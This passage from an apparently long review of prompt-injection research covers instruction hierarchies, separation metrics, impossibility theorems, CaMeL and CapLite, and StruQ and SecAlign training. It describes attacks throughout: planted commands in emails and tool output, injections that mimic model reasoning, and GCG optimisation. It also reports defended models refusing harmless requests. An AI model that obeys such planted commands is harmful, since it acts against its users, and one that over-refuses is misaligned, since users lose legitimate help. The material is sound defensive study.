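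If the label gives the right decision in 99.5% of cases, the theorem's formula, pδ/(1 − p), limits robust accuracy to 0.995 × 0.01 / 0.005 = 199% for a model with 99% standard accuracy. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, this is no limit. A model that goes by the label alone gets 99.5% on both standard and robust accuracy. The formula limits robust accuracy only when standard accuracy is higher than that, and at 99.9% standard accuracy the limit is about 20%.

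The illustration simplifies the problem in a way that exaggerates the tradeoff. Its attacker can alter cues to make planted commands look legitimate and legitimate instructions look planted. A real attacker edits only untrusted text and can't reword what the user typed. Suppose the attacker can disguise only the instructions the model should ignore, and these make up half of all cases. At 99% standard accuracy, the model can then correctly ignore up to 38% of them under attack, instead of 19%. That is still a severe tradeoff. The share of real cases in which the label is enough to decide is unknown and probably varies a lot, from nearly all for a tool that only summarises emails to far fewer for an assistant that handles approvals.

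### Measuring whether models use the label

The label protects only models that use it. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, devised a way to measure this. They give a model g some instructions s and some data d, and add a short command x, called a probe, to one or the other. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where g(s, x + d) is the range of answers the model might give when the probe is in the data, and g(s + x, d) is the range when it is in the instructions. D measures how much the two differ, and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its instructions and data into one text would score zero, because moving the probe from one to the other would change nothing.

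Nobody can compute this exactly because there are too many possible answers, so Zverev and colleagues check for a word that indicates whether the model answered a probe question. In one example, the task is to judge whether a statement is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" will almost certainly appear if the model answers the probe, and almost certainly won't if the model treats it as part of the statement. The practical score is based only on probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, and is the share of these that it does not answer when they are in the data. Utility is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions.

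They built a test set called SEP with 9,160 such cases, and tried to improve the scores by rewording the prompt and by preference training, which makes a preferred answer more likely than an alternative:

| Model | Undefended: separation / utility | Reworded prompt: separation / utility | Preference training: separation / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | not tested |
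| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Starling (7B) | 14.0% / 86.9% | 39.5% / 91.0% | 95.5% / 77.4% |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5% / 67.8% | 52.6% / 62.3% | 95.5% / 50.0% |

Preference training improved separation most, but average utility fell by about 18 points. GPT-4 with a better prompt was an exception, as both of its scores rose, but Zverev and colleagues warn that it may have had an advantage because it helped write the test. The scores in the first column are low partly because the test puts the data in the user's message, and chat models are trained to follow users.

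All of these models are now old, and the probes are harmless questions rather than attacks. A model can also get a high separation score despite a loss of fidelity, because the score counts only obedience.

### Inferring the source from the style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how models internally represent the source of a text. They took neutral passages from the web and put each one under five labels: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning and the model's reply. The words were the same each time, so any consistent difference in the model's internal signals had to come from the label. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from those signals. For any text, the probe gives the probability that the model represents it as coming from the user, which they call "Userness", and similar scores for the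 other sources.

They applied the probe to 200 real conversations in each of four open models. When they relabelled user-written text as tool output, its Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, though it should have dropped to almost zero, and its score for tool output never exceeded 20%. In a separate example, text in the style of a model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct label, 83% with no labels and 85% when labelled as a user's message.

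This confusion predicts which attacks work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent had to summarise a web page containing a planted command. The command was always the same, but the text around it made different claims about where it came from. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest. That is a correlation, but in another experiment they changed the style directly. They reworded attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

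The labels are hard to forge because providers neutralise any copies that users type, as Ye and colleagues explain in a plain-language version of the paper. The models also register the labels, because otherwise the probe could not have learned to read them from neutral text. But style outweighs the labels when the two conflict.

Ye and colleagues argue that this reduces helpfulness, because a model that can't rely on labels has to look for suspicious content and will then also treat similar requests from real users as suspicious. They report that leading closed models now mostly resist the attacks that imitate reasoning, apparently because they have learned to disregard reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. The probe results come from four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may represent sources differently.

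### Which side wins inside the model

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 direct conflicts between the system message and the user, such as one asking for a structured data format and the other for plain prose. A program can check which instruction an answer followed. Each model followed the individual instructions at least 94% of the time when they didn't conflict, but when they did, the share of answers that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

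Comparing these results with a control in which both instructions came from the user isolates the effect of the label. Three models followed an instruction more often when it was in the system message, two showed almost no difference and three followed it less often. In the Gemma 4 family, the label had almost no effect on the smallest model, while the largest followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message than in the control.

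Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message least often, in 10% of conflicts. A probe that read its internal signals just before it answered could predict with 97% accuracy whether it would follow the system message or the user, compared with 80% for a prediction based only on the type of conflict and the phrasing. But a model that is about to follow the user must somehow represent that, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model also represents which one it should follow.

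Balp-Straffon and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence. For four of the conflicts, they found the direction in the model's internal signals that separated the two outcomes, then averaged the four directions. Pushing the signals along this average while the model wrote its answer raised the share of answers that followed the system message from 13% to 53%, excluding garbled answers. The model could therefore follow the system message far more often without retraining. However, they tried this on only one model, and their conflicts concern format and style, not security.

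Kariyappa and Suh found a similar gap between what a model can recognise and what it does. They told Gemma-4-31B in the system message to answer only in English, and a user later asked for a reply in French. With one harmless exchange in between, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight exchanges it never did. When asked directly whether the messages conflicted, it answered correctly almost every time.

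### Why training teaches the wrong cue

Training on conflicting instructions can make a model rely less on role labels. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the original instruction-hierarchy paper. It then tested the model with system messages that contained restrictions, such as a financial assistant that must not recommend specific investments. A sentence telling the model to ignore the restrictions was added to either the system message or the user's message. The developer, who writes the system message, may lift the restrictions this way, but the user may not. Before the training, the model refused 100% of requests when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the developer. Afterwards, it refused 99.8% and 99.2%. On this test, the training made the model less obedient to the developer without making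 it more secure.

This seems to happen because the training examples fit several rules at once. If injections in the training data always appear near the end of the input, a model can learn to ignore whatever comes last. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same kind of problem with weighted sums.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, measured how this affects helpfulness. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The original Llama 3 refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused the second 90% of the time but the first only 6%. Accuracy on the second question fell from 62% to 5%. Adding a single word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless prompt also raised refusals by up to 50%.

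More varied training data can remove such shortcuts. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a model that returned an empty answer because the user's legitimate request came last, where injections had appeared during training. Moving about half of the simulated injections to the beginning of the untrusted text fixed the problem in that example. Wang and colleagues found that their version of Llama 3 recognised instructions partly by the type of task. Adding examples with the system and user texts swapped raised its success against one set of attacks from 33% to 96%, but the model then relied on another shortcut, treating only the text nearest the beginning as instructions. Even a million generated examples can teach a shortcut along with the rule if they all share the same accidental pattern.

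Another remedy is to label untrusted text more clearly. A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) group these numbers into pairs for untrusted text and rotate each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This labels all untrusted text, wherever it appears and whatever it says. They trained several models this way on ordinary instructions, without any attacks. Separation scores on SEP rose by 12 to 44 points compared with the same training without the rotation, and utility hardly changed for most models. Averaged across the models, the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of planted commands, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method assumes that the software always knows which text is only data, so it doesn't help when the user wants the model to follow instructions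 on a web page.

### Predictions

If this comparison is right, security should reduce utility only slightly on tasks where the label and the trusted text determine what the model should do, such as answering exam questions or summarising a page that contains a planted command. Some training methods may reduce utility on these tasks, but others should achieve the same security without the loss. A loss that persisted across many models and methods, despite varied training data, would be evidence against this prediction.

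Some tradeoff probably remains when legitimate guidance arrives in untrusted text, such as the approval for the travel refund or the steps on a wiki page. Models that resist more injections will probably also ignore more of this guidance, unless they get extra information by checking the claim or asking the user. This prediction would be wrong if a model withstood strong adaptive attacks and still acted on such guidance without extra information.

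Any loss of helpfulness that comes from shortcuts should shrink as the training data improve. The same model should refuse fewer harmless requests, at the same level of security, once its training includes injections in different positions, harmless requests that look suspicious, and tasks that require it to keep instruction-like text as content. If better data reduced over-refusal only by letting more attacks through, shortcuts would not be the main cause of over-refusal.

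## Is there a proof that resisting injection must cost usefulness?

No proof so far shows that every model must become less useful as it learns to resist injections. One theorem shows that resisting them reduces usefulness wherever an agent can't tell a legitimate request from an attack. Others concern filters placed in front of a model, or one way of adjusting a model's internal signals. Some proofs instead show that software outside the model can guarantee some kinds of security, though usually with some loss of usefulness.

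### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove their theorem for an agent deciding whether to take some action, such as paying a refund. What the agent observes includes everything available to it at that moment: the conversation, its memory, the output of its tools and the results of any checks it has made. The theorem concerns two situations, w⁺ and w⁻, that meet three conditions:

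- The action is right in w⁺ and wrong in w⁻.
- An attacker can bring about w⁻ by changing only the inputs they control, without contradicting anything the agent has verified.
- The agent observes exactly the same thing in both.

For any such pair and any agent,

P(agent acts in w⁻) + P(agent holds back in w⁺) = 1

The proof takes three lines:

1. The agent observes the same thing in both situations, so it acts with the same probability, p, in both.
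2. It wrongly acts in w⁻ with probability p and wrongly holds back in w⁺ with probability 1 − p.
3. These add up to 1.

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 50% or more, and a deterministic agent always gets one of the two situations wrong. Training can only trade one error for the other. If it lowers the chance of paying from 90% to 10%, the agent pays 10% of fraudulent requests instead of 90%, but it also blocks 90% of genuine requests instead of 10%.

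Suppose an agent receives 1,000 travel-refund emails in a year that claim the department head's approval, 980 honest and 20 fraudulent, and can't tell which are which. If it always pays, it makes 20 mistakes. If it never pays, it makes 980, and if it tosses a coin, about 500. The lowest possible number of mistakes is the size of the smaller group, so the theorem doesn't imply that half of all decisions are wrong. But the fraudulent group may grow, because fraudsters who learn that the agent always pays will send more emails.

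This tradeoff is strictly unavoidable only while the agent lacks the information to tell the two situations apart. If the agent can look up approvals in a system outsiders can't edit, it will observe different things in each situation, and the theorem no longer applies to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this limit, and add that they have not proved that indistinguishable pairs exist in every deployment.

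They do argue informally that some will usually remain. An attacker can invent any number of stories, and each method of checking covers only some of them. Cryptography can confirm a sender's identity, for instance, but it doesn't help with an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and might leave. If the story is true, confirming the meeting is in the user's interest. They conclude that a fully autonomous agent will "always face a tradeoff".

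That is plausible for an agent that handles all of someone's correspondence, but much less so for one that only summarises it. In most of their email experiments, the user's instructions had already settled the matter, so the results don't show how common truly indistinguishable pairs are.

### When to drop a suspicious passage

An agent that can't be certain still has to choose, and the better choice depends on what each mistake costs. Hermon and colleagues give a rule for a system that must either keep a suspicious passage or drop it. Let α be the probability that keeping the passage is unsafe, C_sec the cost of a successful attack and C_fid the cost of losing a passage that the task needed. Keeping the passage costs α · C_sec on average, and dropping it costs (1 − α) · C_fid. Dropping is therefore better when

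α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose a translator works on contracts and has no other tools. Leaving out a sentence costs $950, while obeying a planted command only spoils a sentence, which costs $50 to fix. The threshold is 950/1,000, so the translator should keep any passage that is less than 95% likely to be unsafe. For a payments agent, dropping a line from a genuine invoice might cause a delay that costs $10, while a fraudulent payment costs $9,990. Its threshold is 10/10,000, or 0.1%.

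The translator should then keep a passage with a 2% chance of being unsafe, because it loses $1 on average by keeping it and $931 by dropping it. The payments agent should drop the same passage, because it loses about $200 on average by keeping it and about $10 by dropping it.

Hermon and colleagues prove from this that no fixed choice is best for every deployment. For any passage with α strictly between 0 and 1, some costs put the threshold below α and others put it above. The proof covers only policies that ignore the deployment, so one model could serve both the translator and the payments agent well if the system message described the stakes.

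The rule also doesn't fix α, which depends partly on the model. If a fifth of the suspicious passages are attacks and the model obeys one attack in a hundred, keeping a suspicious passage causes harm about 0.2% of the time, and the payments agent should drop it. If the model obeys only one attack in a thousand, the rate of harm falls to about 0.02%, and the agent should keep the passage. In this case, making the model more secure also makes it more faithful to the text.

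Real systems can also ask the user, try the action in an isolated copy of the system, continue with fewer permissions, or keep the passage as content while giving it no authority. Hermon and colleagues point out that these options have drawbacks, such as delays and extra work for the user. In the translator example, keeping the sentence as content is the right answer, so any loss of usefulness comes from a model failing to do that reliably.

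### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove an impossibility result about a filter that rewrites prompts before a model reads them. Their definitions are as follows:

- X is the space of all prompts. It is connected, meaning that it is all in one piece.
- f(x) is a score for how badly the model behaves when given prompt x. It is continuous, so a small enough change to the prompt changes the score only slightly.
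- A prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ, and unsafe if f(x) is above it. Some prompts of each kind exist.
- D is the filter, which turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x).

The theorem is that D can't have all three of these properties at once: it is continuous, it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and it is complete, meaning that f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt. The proof assumes the first two and shows that the third fails:

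1. If D leaves each of a series of prompts unchanged and the series approaches some prompt z, then D leaves z unchanged too, because it is continuous.
2. D leaves all safe prompts unchanged, so it also leaves unchanged any prompt that a series of safe prompts approaches.
3. At least one prompt of this kind, z, is not itself safe. Otherwise the safe prompts would form a separate piece of the space, but the space is all in one piece.
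4. The score of z is exactly τ. It can't be higher, because scores below τ approach it, and it can't be lower, because z isn't safe.
5. Since D leaves z unchanged, f(D(z)) = τ. This is not below τ, so D is not complete.

Each assumption is necessary. For example, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. A filter that leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and sends the rest to 0 is complete, but it isn't continuous, because it jumps at 0.5.

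Bhatt and colleagues say the theorem does not cover several defenses, including training the model itself, changing its architecture, blocking prompts outright, filtering the model's output and having a person review it. The theorem therefore can't show that training a model to resist injections makes it less useful. Even for filters, there are three reasons to doubt that the theorem implies much practical loss.

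#### The failure may be harmless

The theorem guarantees only that some prompt will still score exactly at the threshold after filtering. In the example with numbers, a filter could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and replace each higher number x with 1 − x, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. This filter is continuous, changes no safe prompt, and puts every prompt except 0.5 below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues agree that the result is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

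They also prove a stronger theorem, that a whole region of prompts remains above the threshold. This theorem requires the score to rise much faster towards the unsafe prompts than it changes along the path the filter moves prompts, so it doesn't apply to a filter that moves prompts in the direction where the score falls fastest.

Their experiments illustrate both cases. They sorted prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo into a grid by how indirectly each asked for something harmful and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated filters that move prompts from one cell to another. One filter moved prompts almost at right angles to the safest direction and left 68 cells unsafe on a smoothed version of the grid, though the theorem guaranteed only 3. Another filter, which could jump to a safe cell, left 55 unsafe when limited to one step, 3 when limited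 to five and none when limited to eight.

#### Real prompts are discrete

A prompt is a string of characters, and no string lies partway between two that differ by one character. The space of real prompts is therefore not connected, so the proof fails at its third step. Bhatt and colleagues reply that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. But the prompt z that the theorem guarantees may then be one of the points added to connect the space, rather than a real prompt.

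It's also unclear why a useful filter should be continuous. Changing a single word can turn a description of a payment into an order to make one, so a good filter may have to treat very similar prompts differently.

#### Losing information is not always a loss

Bhatt and colleagues have a separate theorem for finite sets of prompts, which doesn't depend on continuity. If a filter is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. The filter turns an unsafe prompt u into some safe prompt, D(u), and because it leaves safe prompts unchanged, it also turns D(u) into D(u).

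They correctly describe this as destroying information. But suppose u is an email with a planted command and D(u) is the same email without it. The filter has destroyed only the command, so a user who asks when the meeting is loses nothing, while one who wants a full translation or a list of suspicious emails does lose something. For the second user, it would be better to train the model to translate or report the command without obeying it. The original email would then count as safe, and the filter would not change it.

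### A proof about steering

Another theorem does connect safer behaviour with a loss of helpfulness. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies steering, the method Balp-Straffon and colleagues used, in which a model's internal signals are pushed in a fixed direction while it writes.

Let r be the strength of the push. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (always bad) to +1 (always good), and measure helpfulness as the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly. Under their assumptions, where B₀ and P₀ are the two measures without steering,

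behaviour ≥ tanh(c·r + artanh B₀)

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + m·r²))

and c, k and m are constants that depend on the model and the question. For small r, the guaranteed improvement in behaviour grows in proportion to r, but the limit on helpfulness falls only in proportion to r². With convenient values of c = 1, k = 1 and m = 0.5, and a model that starts at B₀ = 0 and P₀ = 80%, the formulas give:

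| Strength of the push | Behaviour score, at least | Helpfulness, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 79.9% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 72.7% |
| 3 | 0.995 | 42.1% |

A gentle push therefore barely reduces usefulness, while a strong one reduces it a lot. This result assumes that, on unrelated questions, steering acts like random noise on the model's likeliest answers, which is reasonable when the push is the same for every question. The limit doesn't carry over to training, which can adjust a model's response to each kind of input separately and can include unrelated questions to keep those answers intact. The experiments also studied harmful or racist output rather than obedience to planted commands.

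### Security from outside the model

Software around the model can guarantee some kinds of security even if the model obeys every command it reads. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of this for agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted text. A program called a monitor permits or denies each use of a tool. Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

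The theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if, as soon as it reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. For example, an agent that looks up the user's account number and then reads an email can no longer fetch web pages, so a command planted in the email can't make it send the number to an attacker's site. Two of the theorem's conditions are that each injection triggers only one tool call and that the model doesn't use private data to decide when to obey.

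The summary doesn't require fetching anything, so this security doesn't make the agent less useful for that task. But an agent that has to reply to the email can't if it has lost the ability to send. Dongol notes that the definition of security doesn't measure this loss, because the imaginary agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. A monitor that denied everything would therefore also meet the definition.

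User approval can restore the ability to reply, but the result depends on what the user approves. If the user approves only the use of the email tool, a planted command can use up that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the real reply. If the user approves the exact message, the command can send nothing else. An attacker who sees when messages arrive may still learn whether the private data matched the approved reply, but this is a far smaller leak.

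#### CaMeL

CaMeL is a well-known system that also fixes the plan first. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to use. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts or summarises what the program asks for, but has no tools of its own. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against security rules.

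Suppose a user asks for Julie to be sent a Slack message summarizing the job applicants, and the applicant database contains a command to email the data to an outsider. The command may distort the summary, but it can't add a step that sends an email, because the planning model has already written the program.

The guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues had one CaMeL agent pass the summary to another as part of its instructions. The second agent's planning model treated the planted command as if it came from its user, and added the email. They fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually, and 0.0% with separate channels. The fix lowered utility, but less for more capable models, and only modestly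 for the strongest.

#### CapLite and the price in utility

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, measured a much larger loss with small models. CapLite is their alternative to CaMeL, and doesn't require the model to write a program. It works in four steps:

1. A planner sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and lists every action that will change something, such as a payment or an email.
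2. The model looks up information with tools that can only read.
3. It fills the gaps in the planned actions by choosing from the values it has found.
4. Ordinary code permits an action only if the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what it affects match values in the user's request.

Planted text therefore can't add an action or redirect one, though it can still influence the wording of a message or the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues tested both systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. The table gives averages over 15 open models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

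| System | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 |

CaMeL and CapLite each make these models about half as useful when nobody is attacking, but much of that loss seems to come from the models' limited skill. With CaMeL, eight of the 15 models failed to produce a working program in more than 15% of cases, and one failed in 68%. Gemma-4-12B, which writes such programs reliably, completed 55.5% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 63.4% without it. CaMeL also reduced successful attacks on that model from 357 to zero. With CapLite, 43% of the failures that occurred when nobody was attacking happened because the plan left out a necessary action.

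Xu and colleagues also tested eight of the models without CapLite's final check, which compares each action with the user's request. Utility without an attack rose by 5.6 points, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. So the check accounts for only a small part of the loss in utility.

Some of that part comes from the missing information described in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. For example, when a user says "pay the invoice", the amount appears only in the invoice, so CapLite asks the user to confirm it. The tests had nobody to answer, so each of these questions counted as a failure. These questions made up 8% to 12% of all failures.

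#### Counting the questions

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like this are unfair to the secure systems. Such defences have lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but the defended agents can't get help from the user in these tests. The undefended agents act without approval in the same tests, although many real products require approval before every important action. A fairer comparison would count how many tasks each agent completes with a given number of approvals.

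By this measure, security can make an agent more convenient. Even a basic system that tracks where data came from asked for approval only when untrusted text might have influenced an action. This reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The researchers' agent, Prudentia, takes the security rules into account when it plans. With no approvals allowed, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, an earlier secure agent. It needed no approvals on WASP, a set of web tasks in which the right actions never depend on untrusted text.

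Where the actions do depend on untrusted text, one well-chosen question can replace several. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the whole email, then carry out all ten items without asking again. This interrupts the user nine fewer times than asking about each action, but the user has to read the email carefully enough to notice if someone has planted an eleventh item.

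## What does training a model to ignore injected instructions cost on ordinary tasks?

Training a model with a careful recipe lowers its score by about three points at most on any benchmark of ordinary tasks, and often by less than one. An earlier recipe lowered one model's score by more than 50 points on tasks with tools, where injections matter most. Models trained with the careful recipe resist attacks about as well or better, so most of the larger loss came from flawed training data rather than from security itself. But both recipes train on attacks fixed in advance, so these figures measure only the loss from learning to resist fairly weak attacks.

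### The first instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues trained on examples where instructions agree as well as examples where they conflict, because a model that saw only conflicts might learn to ignore every lower-ranked instruction. To make the agreeing examples, they had a language model write requests with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each into its pieces: write a poem, use Spanish, use 20 lines. They placed the pieces at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the whole request were in the system message.

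The second kind of training example contained conflicting instructions. The target was the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text, or a refusal if it could not proceed. For tasks like summarising, the researchers got these answers by adding a system message that told a model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases where the injection still worked, then trained GPT-3.5 on the rest without the added message. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections that confused the original one.

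Some training methods treat every instruction in a web page or tool result as an attack. This makes the training data simple, but it teaches the model to ignore a wiki page even when the user has asked it to follow the steps there.

One copy of GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned with examples of the instruction hierarchy, and another received the same fine-tuning without them. The hierarchy examples improved robustness by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system message. Robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to switch off a model's safety rules, rose by more than 30% even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. Both copies did about equally well on general tests such as trivia questions.

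Over-refusal got worse on two tests. One asked innocent questions about the system message, such as "do you have access to a browser tool?" The other wrapped permitted requests in the text of known jailbreaks. Both tests were designed to use requests near the border between harmless and hostile. On most other tests, the model followed harmless lower-ranked instructions almost as well as the comparison copy. Wallace and colleagues were confident that more data would fix the problem.

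### StruQ

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, compare prompt injection to an old fault in telephone systems. Early payphones reported that a caller had hung up by sending a 2,600 Hz tone over the same line as the voice, so people could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle into the handset. The cure was to separate commands from data. StruQ attempts the same for language models in three steps:

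1. Ordinary software puts the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved markers.
2. The software deletes any copies of these markers from the data. It repeats this until nothing changes, because deleting one copy can join the text on either side into another.
3. The developers fine-tune the model on instructions with known good answers. Half of the examples stay as they are. In a quarter, the data end with an instruction taken from another example. In the last quarter, the data contain a fake reply to the real instruction and then a new instruction, as if the first task were finished. The target is always the answer to the trusted instruction.

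Examples that have no data part stay unchanged even if they fall in the attacked half.

Chen and colleagues measured utility by having GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Llama-7B won 67.2% of these comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.6% after StruQ. Mistral-7B won 80.0% and 78.7%, a difference barely larger than chance would produce.

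StruQ cut the success rate of every hand-written attack to 2% or less, from as much as 96%. It was much less effective against GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string that makes the injected instruction work. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral.

### SecAlign

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), from a partly overlapping team, attributes this weakness to StruQ's training goal. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a language model can produce so many answers that this has little effect on the probability of the one the attacker wants. In an image classifier with ten classes, making the right answer more likely would automatically make the wrong ones less likely.

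SecAlign therefore trains on pairs. For each injected input x, the preferred answer y⁺ responds to the trusted instruction and the rejected answer y⁻ responds to the planted one. Nobody has to write these by hand. The planted instruction comes from another example in the same dataset, whose recorded answer becomes y⁻. Training then minimises the average of the DPO loss

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

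where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the same probability before training, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is 0.1.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the probability of the preferred answer unchanged and makes the rejected one e⁵⁰ times less likely. The expression in square brackets is then 50, and the loss drops to about 0.007. Changes that large happen because any particular long answer has a tiny probability to begin with. StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected answers to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without changing that of the preferred answers.

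The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and every training input contains an injection, so the loss doesn't directly reward good work on clean inputs. The comparison with π₀ limits how much the model changes, as does the fact that SecAlign trains only a small set of added weights.

This seemed to be enough. When their answers were again compared with text-davinci-003's, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct won as often as before, whereas StruQ lowered the Llama model's win rate by about 4.5 points. The most successful optimised attack worked in 1% of cases for Mistral and 8% for Llama, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ.

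### Larger losses in independent tests

A comparison with text-davinci-003 can hide a loss, because two models may both beat a weak opponent while one is clearly worse than the other. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, compared the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct models with their own undefended version instead. A defended model of equal quality would win half of those comparisons. They also scored the answers against known correct ones, on seven basic language tasks and on exam questions:

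| Model | Language tasks | Exam questions | Wins against the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 | 0.45 | – |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.35 | 21.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.34 | 36.4% |

Versions trained from a model that had already been instruction-tuned lost 10 to 17 points, while versions trained from Meta's base model, which has had no instruction training, lost only 3 to 5. This suggests that much of the loss came from retraining an instruction-tuned model on lower-quality answers.

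The defences were also less secure than their developers had reported. The original tests mostly used a single planted command, "Print exactly Hacked!" When Jia and colleagues planted many different tasks, the GCG attack scored 0.80 and 0.88 against StruQ on their two benchmarks, and 0.24 and 0.72 against SecAlign. A score of 1 means the attack succeeded completely.

They also tested GPT-4o mini, the first model in which OpenAI deployed the instruction hierarchy. Its utility was good, but a simple hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75. In the SecAlign paper, another hand-written attack succeeded against the same model only 1% of the time. In that test, the planted text arrived as tool output, the lowest rank in the hierarchy, and the planted command was the "Hacked" one. Results this far apart mean that a single attack success rate is a poor measure of a model's robustness unless the test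 resembles the model's intended use.

SecAlign has the same problem that Li and colleagues found in StruQ, where a model answered the first of two harmless questions and refused the second. The Llama 3 version refused the second exam question 34% of the time and the Mistral version 90%. Suspicious words such as "override" are a smaller problem for trained models than for separate filters. The trained models refused at most 16% of harmless prompts containing such words, compared with 7% for undefended Llama and 3% for undefended Mistral. The jump of nearly 50 points came from a commercial filter that checks prompts before a model sees them.

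### Meta-SecAlign

The largest loss came to light when the developers of SecAlign applied it to a bigger model. Llama-3.3-70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence, and 6.2% after SecAlign. *Meta-SecAlign* keeps the DPO loss but changes the training examples. One of them is built around a request for a recipe:

1. The trusted instruction is to provide a recipe for a given dish, and the data say "Omelette".
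2. The developers pick another instruction from the dataset, a question about the origins of yoga, and add it to the data. It comes after the original data in 45% of examples and before them in another 45%. In the remaining 10%, it follows a fake reply containing an omelette recipe.
3. They give the undefended model the recipe request without the injection. Its answer becomes the preferred one.
4. They ask the undefended model the yoga question by itself. Its answer becomes the rejected one.
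5. They train the model on 19,157 such examples for three passes.

The third and fourth steps use the undefended model to generate answers because SecAlign's recorded answers came from text-davinci-003, and training a strong 2024 model to prefer those also pulls it towards the older model's style and quality. When the model trains on its own answers, it has less to learn besides which instruction to follow. The undefended model doesn't need to be secure to generate these answers, because it receives each instruction separately.

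Both changes matter, as this comparison on Llama-3.3-70B shows:

| Position of injections | Source of the answers | AgentDojo tasks completed | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | Attack success on SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 59.8% | 67.7% | 99.7% |
| Never at the start | The model itself | 15.5% | 59.9% | 4.0% |
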